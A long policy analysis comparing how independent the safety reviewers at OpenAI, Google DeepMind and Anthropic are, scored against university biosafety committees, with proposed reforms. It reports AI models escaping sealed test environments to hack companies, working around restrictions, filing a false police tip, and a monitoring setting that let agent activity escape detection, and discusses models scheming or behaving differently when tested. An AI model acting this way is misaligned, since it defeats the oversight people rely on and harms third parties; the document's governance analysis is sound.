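OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several of its models had earlier got onto the internet and hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Not For Private Gain attributes these incidents to a contractor's configuration errors and considers them less serious than OpenAI's. But Anthropic learned of them only through this check, whereas OpenAI's staff had noticed something early on.

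On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable."

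Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The response was broad and burdensome, and no outside body ordered it. It isn't public whether the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, or when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard about the incidents.

The delay matters for formal reviews too. Anthropic's Risk Report claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Amodei and the officer may well have approved that claim before anyone noticed the false tip. The tip alone wouldn't have changed the conclusion, but a pattern of models working around restrictions is evidence about misalignment.

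METR published its review of that part of the Risk Report on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

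This is the most useful outside review of any of the three companies so far, because METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument. An approval based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve, while one based on good safeguards might still apply to the next model. The review also shows the value of access, since the public report alone would have given readers too good an impression of the monitoring. But METR couldn't block anything, and its findings came out about three months after the date the report describes.

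On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the training delay.

So the longest known delay to training at Anthropic was management's choice, made ten days after the company completed its stock listing. This supports the view that founders who control a company are able to be careful. METR's criticism, the officer or the trustees may have influenced them, but none is known to have demanded a delay, and management can resume the training when it chooses. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two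 to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continued.

### Google's missing model card

There is no known case of Google's councils or its Launch Review forum refusing or delaying a Gemini model. The closest thing to a public test of the process is whether Google published its safety evidence before or after it released its models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. It published the first version of the model card, a short document on testing and limitations, 22 days later, on 16 April. In 2023 Google had joined a voluntary agreement with the White House under which companies would publish such reports for significant new models. About 60 British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google had argued that an experimental release didn't need a model card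 yet, and it said it was honouring its commitments.

The review may have been on time even though the document was late. Launch Review, or whichever forum did the job at the time, may have had complete test results in March, while the staff who write for the public took three more weeks. But if a reviewer had insisted on a finished, publishable case before approving the launch, there would have been no gap. Either Google's reviewers didn't ask for one or they asked and didn't get it, and everyone had a reason not to argue because the release was labelled "experimental".

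### How to read a record with so few vetoes

Kolter's two requests appear to be the only publicly known formal objections that any current reviewing body has made to a launch. A committee could have this record whether it was very good or very bad.

Suppose two committees each review 20 models, six of which start out with a serious problem. Staff know that the first committee is strict, so they fix five of the six before submitting them, and the committee blocks the other one. The second committee spots only one of its six, blocks that model and approves the rest. Each committee has blocked one model in 20, but the second has also approved five with serious problems.

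To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what happened before the formal decision. Kolter's account of delays caused by requests for data is such evidence, and it favours the committee, at least on releases. Such evidence would be even harder to find at Anthropic, because there is no veto to record if the officer privately persuades Amodei to drop a plan or Amodei persuades the officer to stop worrying.

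A third possibility is that the reviewers never saw the dangerous cases. This fits the Indian test, Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, and quite possibly the Hugging Face attack. Biosafety committees have had the same problem when institutions lacked a process for sending them the relevant experiments, and a committee's strictness makes no difference to a project it never reviews.

Most of the harm that has become public also happened in tests and internal use, outside the scope of launch decisions. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company had built its best protections for customers and left some internal tests without them. Reviewers who asked for those protections before earlier launches may deserve some of the credit for them. If so, release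 review has worked fairly well but covers too little.

Known delays show that warnings can be held up for weeks at two leading developers, but not how often this happens. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's message board and the alert that exposed the agents, and Anthropic took two months over the false tip. These cases became public because something went wrong. If an engineer at Google had reported a worrying result on a Monday and managers had stopped the test that afternoon, nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

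Kolter's two cases would be the easiest place to start. If OpenAI disclosed how long each delay lasted and what changed in the model or its safeguards before launch, outsiders could begin to judge which of the two imaginary committees Kolter's committee resembles.

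## Comparing the companies' reviewers with a biosafety committee

Too few formal objections are public to rank the reviewers by what they have stopped, so the table below compares their written rules. A 2 means the published rules largely protect the reviewer's independence on that question, a 1 means they partly do, and a 0 means they barely do. "Unknown" means the company hasn't published the answer, not necessarily that the answer is bad.

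The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) in this comparison belongs to a university that receives NIH funding. Anthropic's column covers the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) together. Most of Anthropic's credit depends on who makes ordinary decisions, because the trustees usually learn of those decisions afterwards.

| Question | University IBC | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Google DeepMind's bodies | Anthropic's RSO, board and LTBT |
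|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who appoints and removes them? | 1: university leaders appoint, NIH approves the membership | 2: the nonprofit's directors, only one of whom is a manager | Unknown | 1: trustees choose their successors, but the chief executive may be able to replace the officer |
| 2. What stakes do they have, and are there outsiders? | 2: two outsiders, and members with a direct interest step aside | 1: no employees, but one member runs a major customer | Unknown | 0: two insiders usually decide, and at least one has a huge shareholding |
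| 3. What can they stop, and when? | 2: most risky work needs approval before it starts | 1: releases, with power over training unclear | 1: releases and some internal use | 2: the officer approves development as well as release |
| 4. What are they shown, and have they staff? | 1: a detailed plan, but the applicant writes it | 1: reports on demand, but no known staff | 1: a safety case, but no known staff | 2: a full Risk Report with colleagues' criticism attached |
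| 5. Who can overrule them or rewrite their rules? | 2: NIH writes the rules, after public comment | 1: California must get notice of material changes | 0: Google rewrites its own rules | 1: the board must consult the trust but can ignore it |
| 6. What does the public learn, and who can enforce the rules? | 2: minutes are public, and NIH can cut off funding | 1: California can enforce its agreement, but objections stay secret | 0: no named approver for outsiders to check | 1: Risk Reports and some outside reviews, but little enforcement |
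| **Total, out of 12** | 10 | 7 | 2 to 6 | 7 |
| **Blocking power (question 3) counted twice, out of 14** | 12 | 8 | 3 to 7 | 9 |
| **Weakest answer** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Google's totals are ranges because each of its two unknowns could be worth from 0 to 2 points. Google would come last on either total even if both earned 2.

The biosafety committee has the best rules overall, but OpenAI and Anthropic each do better on one question. OpenAI does better on control over membership, because its executives can't dismiss members of its safety committee, whereas university leaders choose the people who review their university's research. Under Tennessee Tech's *IBC Charter*, for example, the president appoints the members. Anthropic does better on information, because internal criticism accompanies each Risk Report.

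Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI when blocking power counts twice. When each body is judged by its weakest answer, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic and ties with the biosafety committee. The second method is better for assessing Anthropic, because the person with its broadest veto may have a large financial stake in the launch. But it overrates OpenAI, whose committee scores 1 on five questions, while the biosafety committee scores 1 on only two.

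Anthropic's score for blocking power is the most open to dispute, because the officer may not be able to stop a plan that the chief executive wants. If so, the score should be 1, and OpenAI would score higher than Anthropic by all three methods. The scores also measure only the rules, not whether people follow them, so a university committee that never met would still get 10.

### One training run, four reviewers

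Suppose a developer plans to spend three months training its largest model yet. The training data include thousands of virology protocols, and a smaller model trained on the same data did surprisingly well on questions about growing viruses. Staff think the new model might give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, but they can't be sure until it exists.

A biosafety committee wouldn't normally review software, although NIH lets institutions give their committees duties beyond genetic research. Suppose this committee applies its usual rules to the run.

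| Reviewer | Who sees the plan before the run starts? | Who can stop it? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University IBC | Every member, including at least two outsiders | The committee, by withholding approval | The decision, in minutes without proprietary details |
| OpenAI's SSC | Managers, and the committee if they tell it or it asks | Management, and the committee if its approval right covers training | Test results when OpenAI releases the model |
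| Google DeepMind's bodies | Managers, with no reviewer named for this stage | Management, while Launch Review can only refuse a later release | A report on the model, around its release or later |
| Anthropic's RSO, board and LTBT | The officer and the chief executive, and perhaps the trust in a briefing | Probably either of the first two, or the board | A Risk Report, probably after the release |

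The biosafety committee could approve the run on condition that the developer removes the most dangerous protocols and pauses after a month to test the model. The developer would need a second approval to put the protocols back later. But NIH's rules don't explicitly cover anything like this run, so the committee would first have to wait for NIH to set the precautions, which could take longer than the training. If a local resident objected to the committee's decision, the university would have to send NIH the objection and the committee's reply.

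At OpenAI, the danger that staff foresee matches the High threshold for biology, which restricts deployment but not training, so the company could train the model without breaking its framework. Google's rules on misuse also apply mainly to external release. Anthropic comes closest to the university's rule because its officer has to approve relevant development decisions, which should include the decision to train, but no outsider has to agree.

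Suppose the finished model is as dangerous as staff feared, and the company keeps it for internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify an outside body if a model exceeds its risk threshold. Google's framework provides for telling a government only if the model "poses an unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Anthropic wouldn't have to cover the model in a Risk Report, because its rule on internal models concerns misalignment and automated research, not biological weapons. California's emergency services office would get a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

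A refusal would be even harder to see. The university's minutes would record that the committee had rejected the run, but no published rule requires any of the three companies to disclose a run that its reviewer stopped. This is partly why their records contain so few objections.

### Why independence alone is not enough

To stop a hazard, a reviewer has to notice it, object to it and prevail. The chance of all three happening is the product of three separate chances, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

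chance of stopping a hazard = chance of noticing × chance of objecting × chance of prevailing

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on each step.

| Reviewers | Notice | Object | Prevail | Hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Outsiders | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Insiders whose objections carry more weight | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 43% |
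| Outsiders who see little of the evidence | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Outsiders who hear everything insiders notice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% |

In the first two rows, outsiders miss half the hazards but still stop almost twice as many as insiders do, because the company usually overrules the insiders. Insiders would stop as many as outsiders if they prevailed about 56% of the time (0.405 ÷ 0.72). The two groups would also stop equal numbers if outsiders noticed only about 27% of hazards (0.216 ÷ 0.81), which could easily happen if managers decided what the outsiders see.

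A company would stop the most additional hazards by raising whichever chance is lowest. If insiders prevailed 40% of the time instead of 30%, they would stop about seven more hazards in every 100. If they noticed 90% of hazards instead of 80%, they would stop fewer than three more. For OpenAI's safety committee, the lowest may well be the chance of noticing a hazard, since no public record shows that it knew of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. For the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the lowest was the chance of prevailing.

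The chances also affect one another. Suppose a company gives its insiders more power, so that they prevail 60% of the time, but engineers who dislike delays then start telling them less. If the insiders' chance of noticing a hazard falls from 80% to 50%, they stop only 27% of hazards, barely more than before. A powerful reviewer therefore needs a source of information that the people under review can't easily cut off.

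The calculation leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every launch and always won would block every dangerous model, but also every safe and useful one. Outsiders who don't understand the evidence may object to safe models more often, so a company has a legitimate reason, and possibly also a selfish one, to care who reviews its models.

### Where the biosafety comparison breaks down

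A committee that reviews work on dengue virus knows roughly what dengue does. NIH concedes that its Guidelines "cannot anticipate every possible situation," but judges that its existing way of assessing risk so far covers the dangers of organisms made with newer genetic techniques. AI developers can't offer the same reassurance about their next model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, and that a model might conceal dangerous ones. Biosafety committees don't have to consider whether a virus is deliberately doing badly on a test.

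Approval before the start would therefore protect people less in AI than it does in biology. A reviewer could approve the hypothetical run in January on good evidence, and that judgment could be wrong by March. The company would need approval in stages, with tests in between, but by each new stage it would have spent more money and have more reason to finish.

Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. This weakens the comparison but strengthens the case for careful review, because an AI developer may not get the chance a university has to tighten its rules after a minor accident.

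Far more money also depends on an AI reviewer's decision. A refused experiment might cost a laboratory its grant, whereas a delayed launch could cost each of Anthropic's co-founders hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Some biosafety committees skipped required reviews or never met, even though they faced much less pressure, so the same rules would probably work less well at an AI company. The penalties are weaker too, since California's fines would hurt a large developer far less than losing NIH money would hurt a university.

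Qualified outsiders are scarce too. A biosafety committee can send an unfamiliar protocol to a scientist at another university. Most of the people best able to judge an unreleased AI model work for its developer, a competitor, or a testing organization that may depend on developers for access or income. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their outside testers. A local health official could still ask why a launch can't wait, but probably wouldn't spot a badly designed test. If the outsiders were reviewers like this official, their chance of noticing could be nearer to 0.25 than 0.5, and the insiders in the calculation would do better.

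These differences don't justify the gaps that are easiest to close. Google can name the people who approve a model's release before it can predict what the model will be able to do. OpenAI doesn't need new experts to publish the contract that defines its committee's powers.

### How published ratings rank the same companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven volunteer experts grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. On the six questions, Anthropic and OpenAI tie, and Google DeepMind again comes last.

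The index differs partly because three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Only the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate, so a developer could give its safety committee an absolute veto and improve on just that one indicator.

The three companies' whistleblowing policies scored about the same. Averaged over 29 items, Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Anthropic scored 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while the other two scored 10. Anthropic's better overall grade probably comes more from its trust and its record than from its policy. The reviewers judged that OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't lived up to their own whistleblowing policies.

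The index also gives a policy 0 on any item for which no information was found. This rewards openness, but a secretive company with good protections gets the same score as a company with none. If the unknowns in the table of six questions counted as 0, Google would get 2 out of 12. That score would penalize Google fairly for secrecy, but it would be a poor estimate of how its reviewers are appointed.

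The index assesses the power to approve a model mostly under a separate grade for safety frameworks, on which Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google a C. Risk governance is one of four subjects in that grade, and each expert could decide how much weight to give it, so the experts' comments are more useful here than the grades. They criticized OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google can halt a deployment independently of executives.

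The evidence for these grades ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's stock listing. It does include Meta's April 2026 framework, under which models need approval from the company's Chief AI Officer. Under the 2025 version, unnamed senior people made the decision.

The panel's own independence is also open to question. The institute chose its experts partly for having no conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Not every expert grades every subject, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether she graded OpenAI's governance or, if she did, whether her grade affected the result.

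In a second rating, from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was wider than for any other part of risk management, perhaps because companies can borrow governance rules from older industries but still have to invent ways of analysing AI risk. If so, the scientific differences between AI and biology do little to justify falling short of the rules for biosafety committees.

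SaferAI scores companies more on whether a commitment exists than on how well it would work. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median score was 0%. A company can earn that credit whether the officer has no stake in it or is a co-founder with billions of dollars in shares. Scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025) have a similar weakness. Two companies got 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, although management can ignore the advice.

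The two ratings also overlap, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

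## Ways to make internal reviewers more independent, and the evidence for each

A developer could adopt most of the reforms below with a board resolution. The reforms that would help most depend on where its reviewers are weakest. OpenAI's safety committee may mainly need to hear about problems sooner. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, however, is a co-founder with a financial interest in the company, and more information wouldn't change that.

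### Outside members

Biosafety committees must include at least two people who have no tie to the institution apart from their committee membership. An AI developer could do the same, which would improve its answer to question 2, on stakes and outsiders. For example, Google could give outsiders two seats on its Launch Review forum, and Anthropic could require an outside scientist to approve each Risk Report alongside the chief executive and the officer.

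A bolder version puts the whole body outside the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) compared internal and external boards in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Employees on an internal board get information more easily and know how the company works, but senior managers can disband the board, and its members may suffer for objecting. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding. The only ethics board they found with that power was Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the members. Even with a binding contract, a company that ignores the board risks only a claim for breach of contract.

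Paying outside reviewers is a minor cost. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, and members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Staff also have to spend time briefing outside reviewers.

This reform can fail if the company acts without consulting its outsiders. Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Their resignations embarrassed Axon but also removed most of the people who might have objected to its next plan.

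Research on ordinary company boards gives little reason to think that adding outsiders helps by itself. Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance*, pooled 54 studies and found almost no link between board composition and financial performance. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 large US companies. They found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but saw no sign that this made the companies more profitable.

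That pattern can also make simple comparisons misleading. If companies in trouble add outsiders, companies with many outsiders on their boards will tend to perform badly even if the outsiders are helping. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) largely avoided this problem by studying companies that new US rules had forced to add outsiders. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where information was hard to get.

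That is a bad sign for AI developers, whose unreleased models are hard for outsiders to learn about. But all three studies measured company performance, which is a poor guide to safety because a director who does the job well by stopping a dangerous launch may still lower that year's profits.

### Directors with no seat on the commercial board

Two of the five members of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. This helps with questions 1 and 2, because directors who don't set the company's revenue targets have less reason to favor a launch that would meet them. They also hear less about the business, though both can attend the company's board meetings as observers.

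If OpenAI's committee decides by majority, the three members who also sit on the company's board can outvote those who serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI could fix this by reserving most of the committee's seats for directors who serve only the nonprofit. Anthropic and Google would find this harder to copy, since neither has a nonprofit parent with its own board. Anthropic could come close by giving its trustees a vote on every Risk Report.

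The closest evidence comes from audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, compared 88 US companies that had corrected their annual accounts between 1991 and 1999 with similar companies that hadn't. Companies were less likely to need a correction if their audit committee was independent and active, or if it included a financial expert.

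By contrast, *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) found no link between earnings restatements and the independence of the board or audit committee. The study matched 159 companies that restated their earnings in 2000 and 2001 with similar companies. Restatements were less common where an independent director had financial expertise, and more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

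Expertise looks more reliably useful than independence alone, which supports OpenAI's choice of two AI researchers for these seats. But careful companies may both appoint experts and keep good accounts, without one causing the other. Companies also restate their accounts only when somebody catches a mistake, so some with very poor oversight may have had no restatements.

### The committee's own staff, budget and lawyer

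A part-time committee could hire a few analysts who report to its chair, work in the company's offices and read incident reports as they arrive. This would give the committee better information (question 4). At OpenAI, such an analyst might have connected the agents' message board in May 2026 with the suspicious activity in June.

Having its own lawyer would help the committee's directors understand how far they can go in refusing a launch. The company's lawyers are badly placed to advise them on this because they also advise the managers who want the launch. At OpenAI, an independent lawyer could advise the committee on whether its approval right covers training.

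US law already gives audit committees this kind of support. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay for them. Anthropic and Alphabet are both listed, so their audit committees have this right, but the act doesn't extend it to a committee that examines AI models.

If five analysts and a lawyer cost $1 million a year each, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend only 0.12% of it on them. Keeping them independent is harder. An analyst who hopes to join the company's research team next year has a reason to avoid disagreeing with the company, and managers can make any analyst useless by leaving them out of meetings. The committee would need a written right of access and a waiting period before its staff could take other jobs at the company.

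### Protection from removal

Reviewers are freer to object if nobody can dismiss them for it (part of question 1). Schuett and colleagues recommend allowing removal only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and only by a special majority. A company should never be able to remove members for their decisions. They also suggest letting a board choose its own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction.

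Anthropic could apply this to its officer by requiring the trust's consent before the chief executive replaces them. OpenAI could give members of its Safety Advisory Group a single three-year term instead of renewable one-year terms, so that nobody has to please its leadership to be reappointed. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

This protection may leave a company stuck with a reviewer who is lazy or wrong. It also does nothing to stop a company from keeping the reviewer but taking away their work, or from leaving the next vacancy unfilled. Legal security may not be enough in a crisis either. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned as chief executive.

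### Approval before training as well as before release

Under this reform, a developer would need its reviewer's approval to begin a large training run, to continue it past agreed points, to use the model internally and to release it. This would improve a developer's answer to question 3, on what a reviewer can stop and when.

There is some evidence that reviewing a model only once it is finished misses problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model. The share of cases in which o3 talked about being tested rose from 2% early in one part of its training to more than 20% later. The paper also reports that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, can increase during training and then disappear. The finished model might look fine even though an earlier version had shown clear warning signs.

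Stopping a 90-day training run for two four-day reviews would make it eight days longer, or about 9%. If training continued during the reviews, they would cause no delay unless the reviewer objected, but a model that had become dangerous would be trained for up to four more days. A company could let most runs continue during review and stop only those where an early test had raised concern.

The reform would fail if managers could decide which runs count. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" before publishing its model card, and a developer could similarly call a huge run an experiment. A rule based on computing power would be harder to get around, though someone would still have to check the figures.

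### Published votes or minutes

A company could publish each decision within, say, three months, with the vote, any conditions and the reasons for dissent, after removing anything that would help an attacker. This would improve the answer to question 6, on what the public learns. Even if the company published only a three-to-two tally, outsiders would learn that some reviewers had concerns about a launch, though not what those concerns were.

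AI companies' ethics boards have mostly published less than this. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week but doesn't release them, although it has sometimes let reporters into its meetings. Axon's board published two annual reports.

The usual objection is that people speak less frankly when they know that others will read their words. The US Federal Reserve provided a good test in 1993, when members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed would eventually publish transcripts of their meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after. They found evidence that members prepared better but also conformed more. On balance, the better preparation seemed to matter more.

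The Fed releases those transcripts about five years later, which would be much too late for an AI model. A shorter delay could make reviewers more cautious about what they say, or lead them to settle disagreements privately before the meeting. Publishing votes and written reasons without a transcript would avoid some of these effects.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Many banks and other listed companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who help and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's risk management works and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

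At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers who train a model, and the second would be the safety team that tests it for dangerous abilities. The internal auditors would check, normally without repeating the tests, whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability and whether anyone had pressed the safety team to soften its conclusions.

The case for an internal audit function comes mainly from Jonas Schuett of GovAI. His paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the concern that part-time directors rely on executives, who may tell the directors only what they want to hear. A chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report of how serious a risk is. The main improvement is therefore on question 4.

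Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead its board. The company might never test for some dangers, or a model might behave differently in the real world than in the laboratory. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and they want to finish. A model might also learn to behave well only when someone is testing it. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements. They could also take complaints from employees who don't trust their managers.

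When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. The European code has since made internal audit, or an equivalent, part of its standard arrangement, and the White House accord requires an internal team to check safety controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical choices that Schuett left open, such as how often to audit and who should do the work if it must be both independent and secret.

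Audits can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest. For example, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

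He also acknowledges internal audit's weaknesses. Managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Auditors also can't stop a launch, so their usefulness depends on the directors who read their reports.

The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mostly correlational. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. The best-known research on independent risk management covers the second line at banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee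 met often and included a director with financial experience.

Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk in the next.

This doesn't prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid reckless loans. If so, giving a reckless bank a well-paid risk officer would change little. Using the previous year's score helps show which came first but doesn't rule out a shared cause. A better test would need a regulator to impose strong risk officers on some banks for reasons unrelated to how cautious those banks already were.

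In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security, partly because the staff who brought in revenue had more status than the staff who checked them. AI developers could easily make the same mistake.

### Embedded assessors and the September pledges

Embedded assessors are outside experts who work inside a company, ideally with access close to an employee's. They improve the answers to questions 4 and 6 because they can inform both the reviewers and the public, but they can't block anything.

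Embedding outside assessors has precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and bank supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest banks. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so that much of it was likely to escape monitoring. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would very probably have missed this.

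METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had planned on two, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could fill gaps in their evidence. They still couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an outside team "ongoing access," with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the team's reports but couldn't cut a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman responded the same day by promising independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

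Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company said in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. This arrangement is awkward because Anthropic will be paying the firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Developers would all contribute to a pooled fund, and somebody else could choose the evaluators.

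The same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They oppose significant commercial ties between an evaluator and the developer, and any payment that depends on the findings. They also call for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture may have difficulty meeting the first condition because it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI.

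Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, which is similar to the rule for external reviewers of its Risk Reports.

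### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI took longer and offered less. The principles it published on 22 September included time for developers to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on accounts by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

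| Assessor | What it examines | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who specialize in reading models' internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
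| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

This falls short of employee-like access, as Transluce acknowledges. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week and four-month periods are also much shorter than the ongoing access Amodei promised.

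OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. It can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic.

The arrangement for disputes is better, and it gives the Safety and Security Committee a real role. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and, if that fails, to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This would give its members badly needed evidence about OpenAI's tests that managers hadn't filtered.

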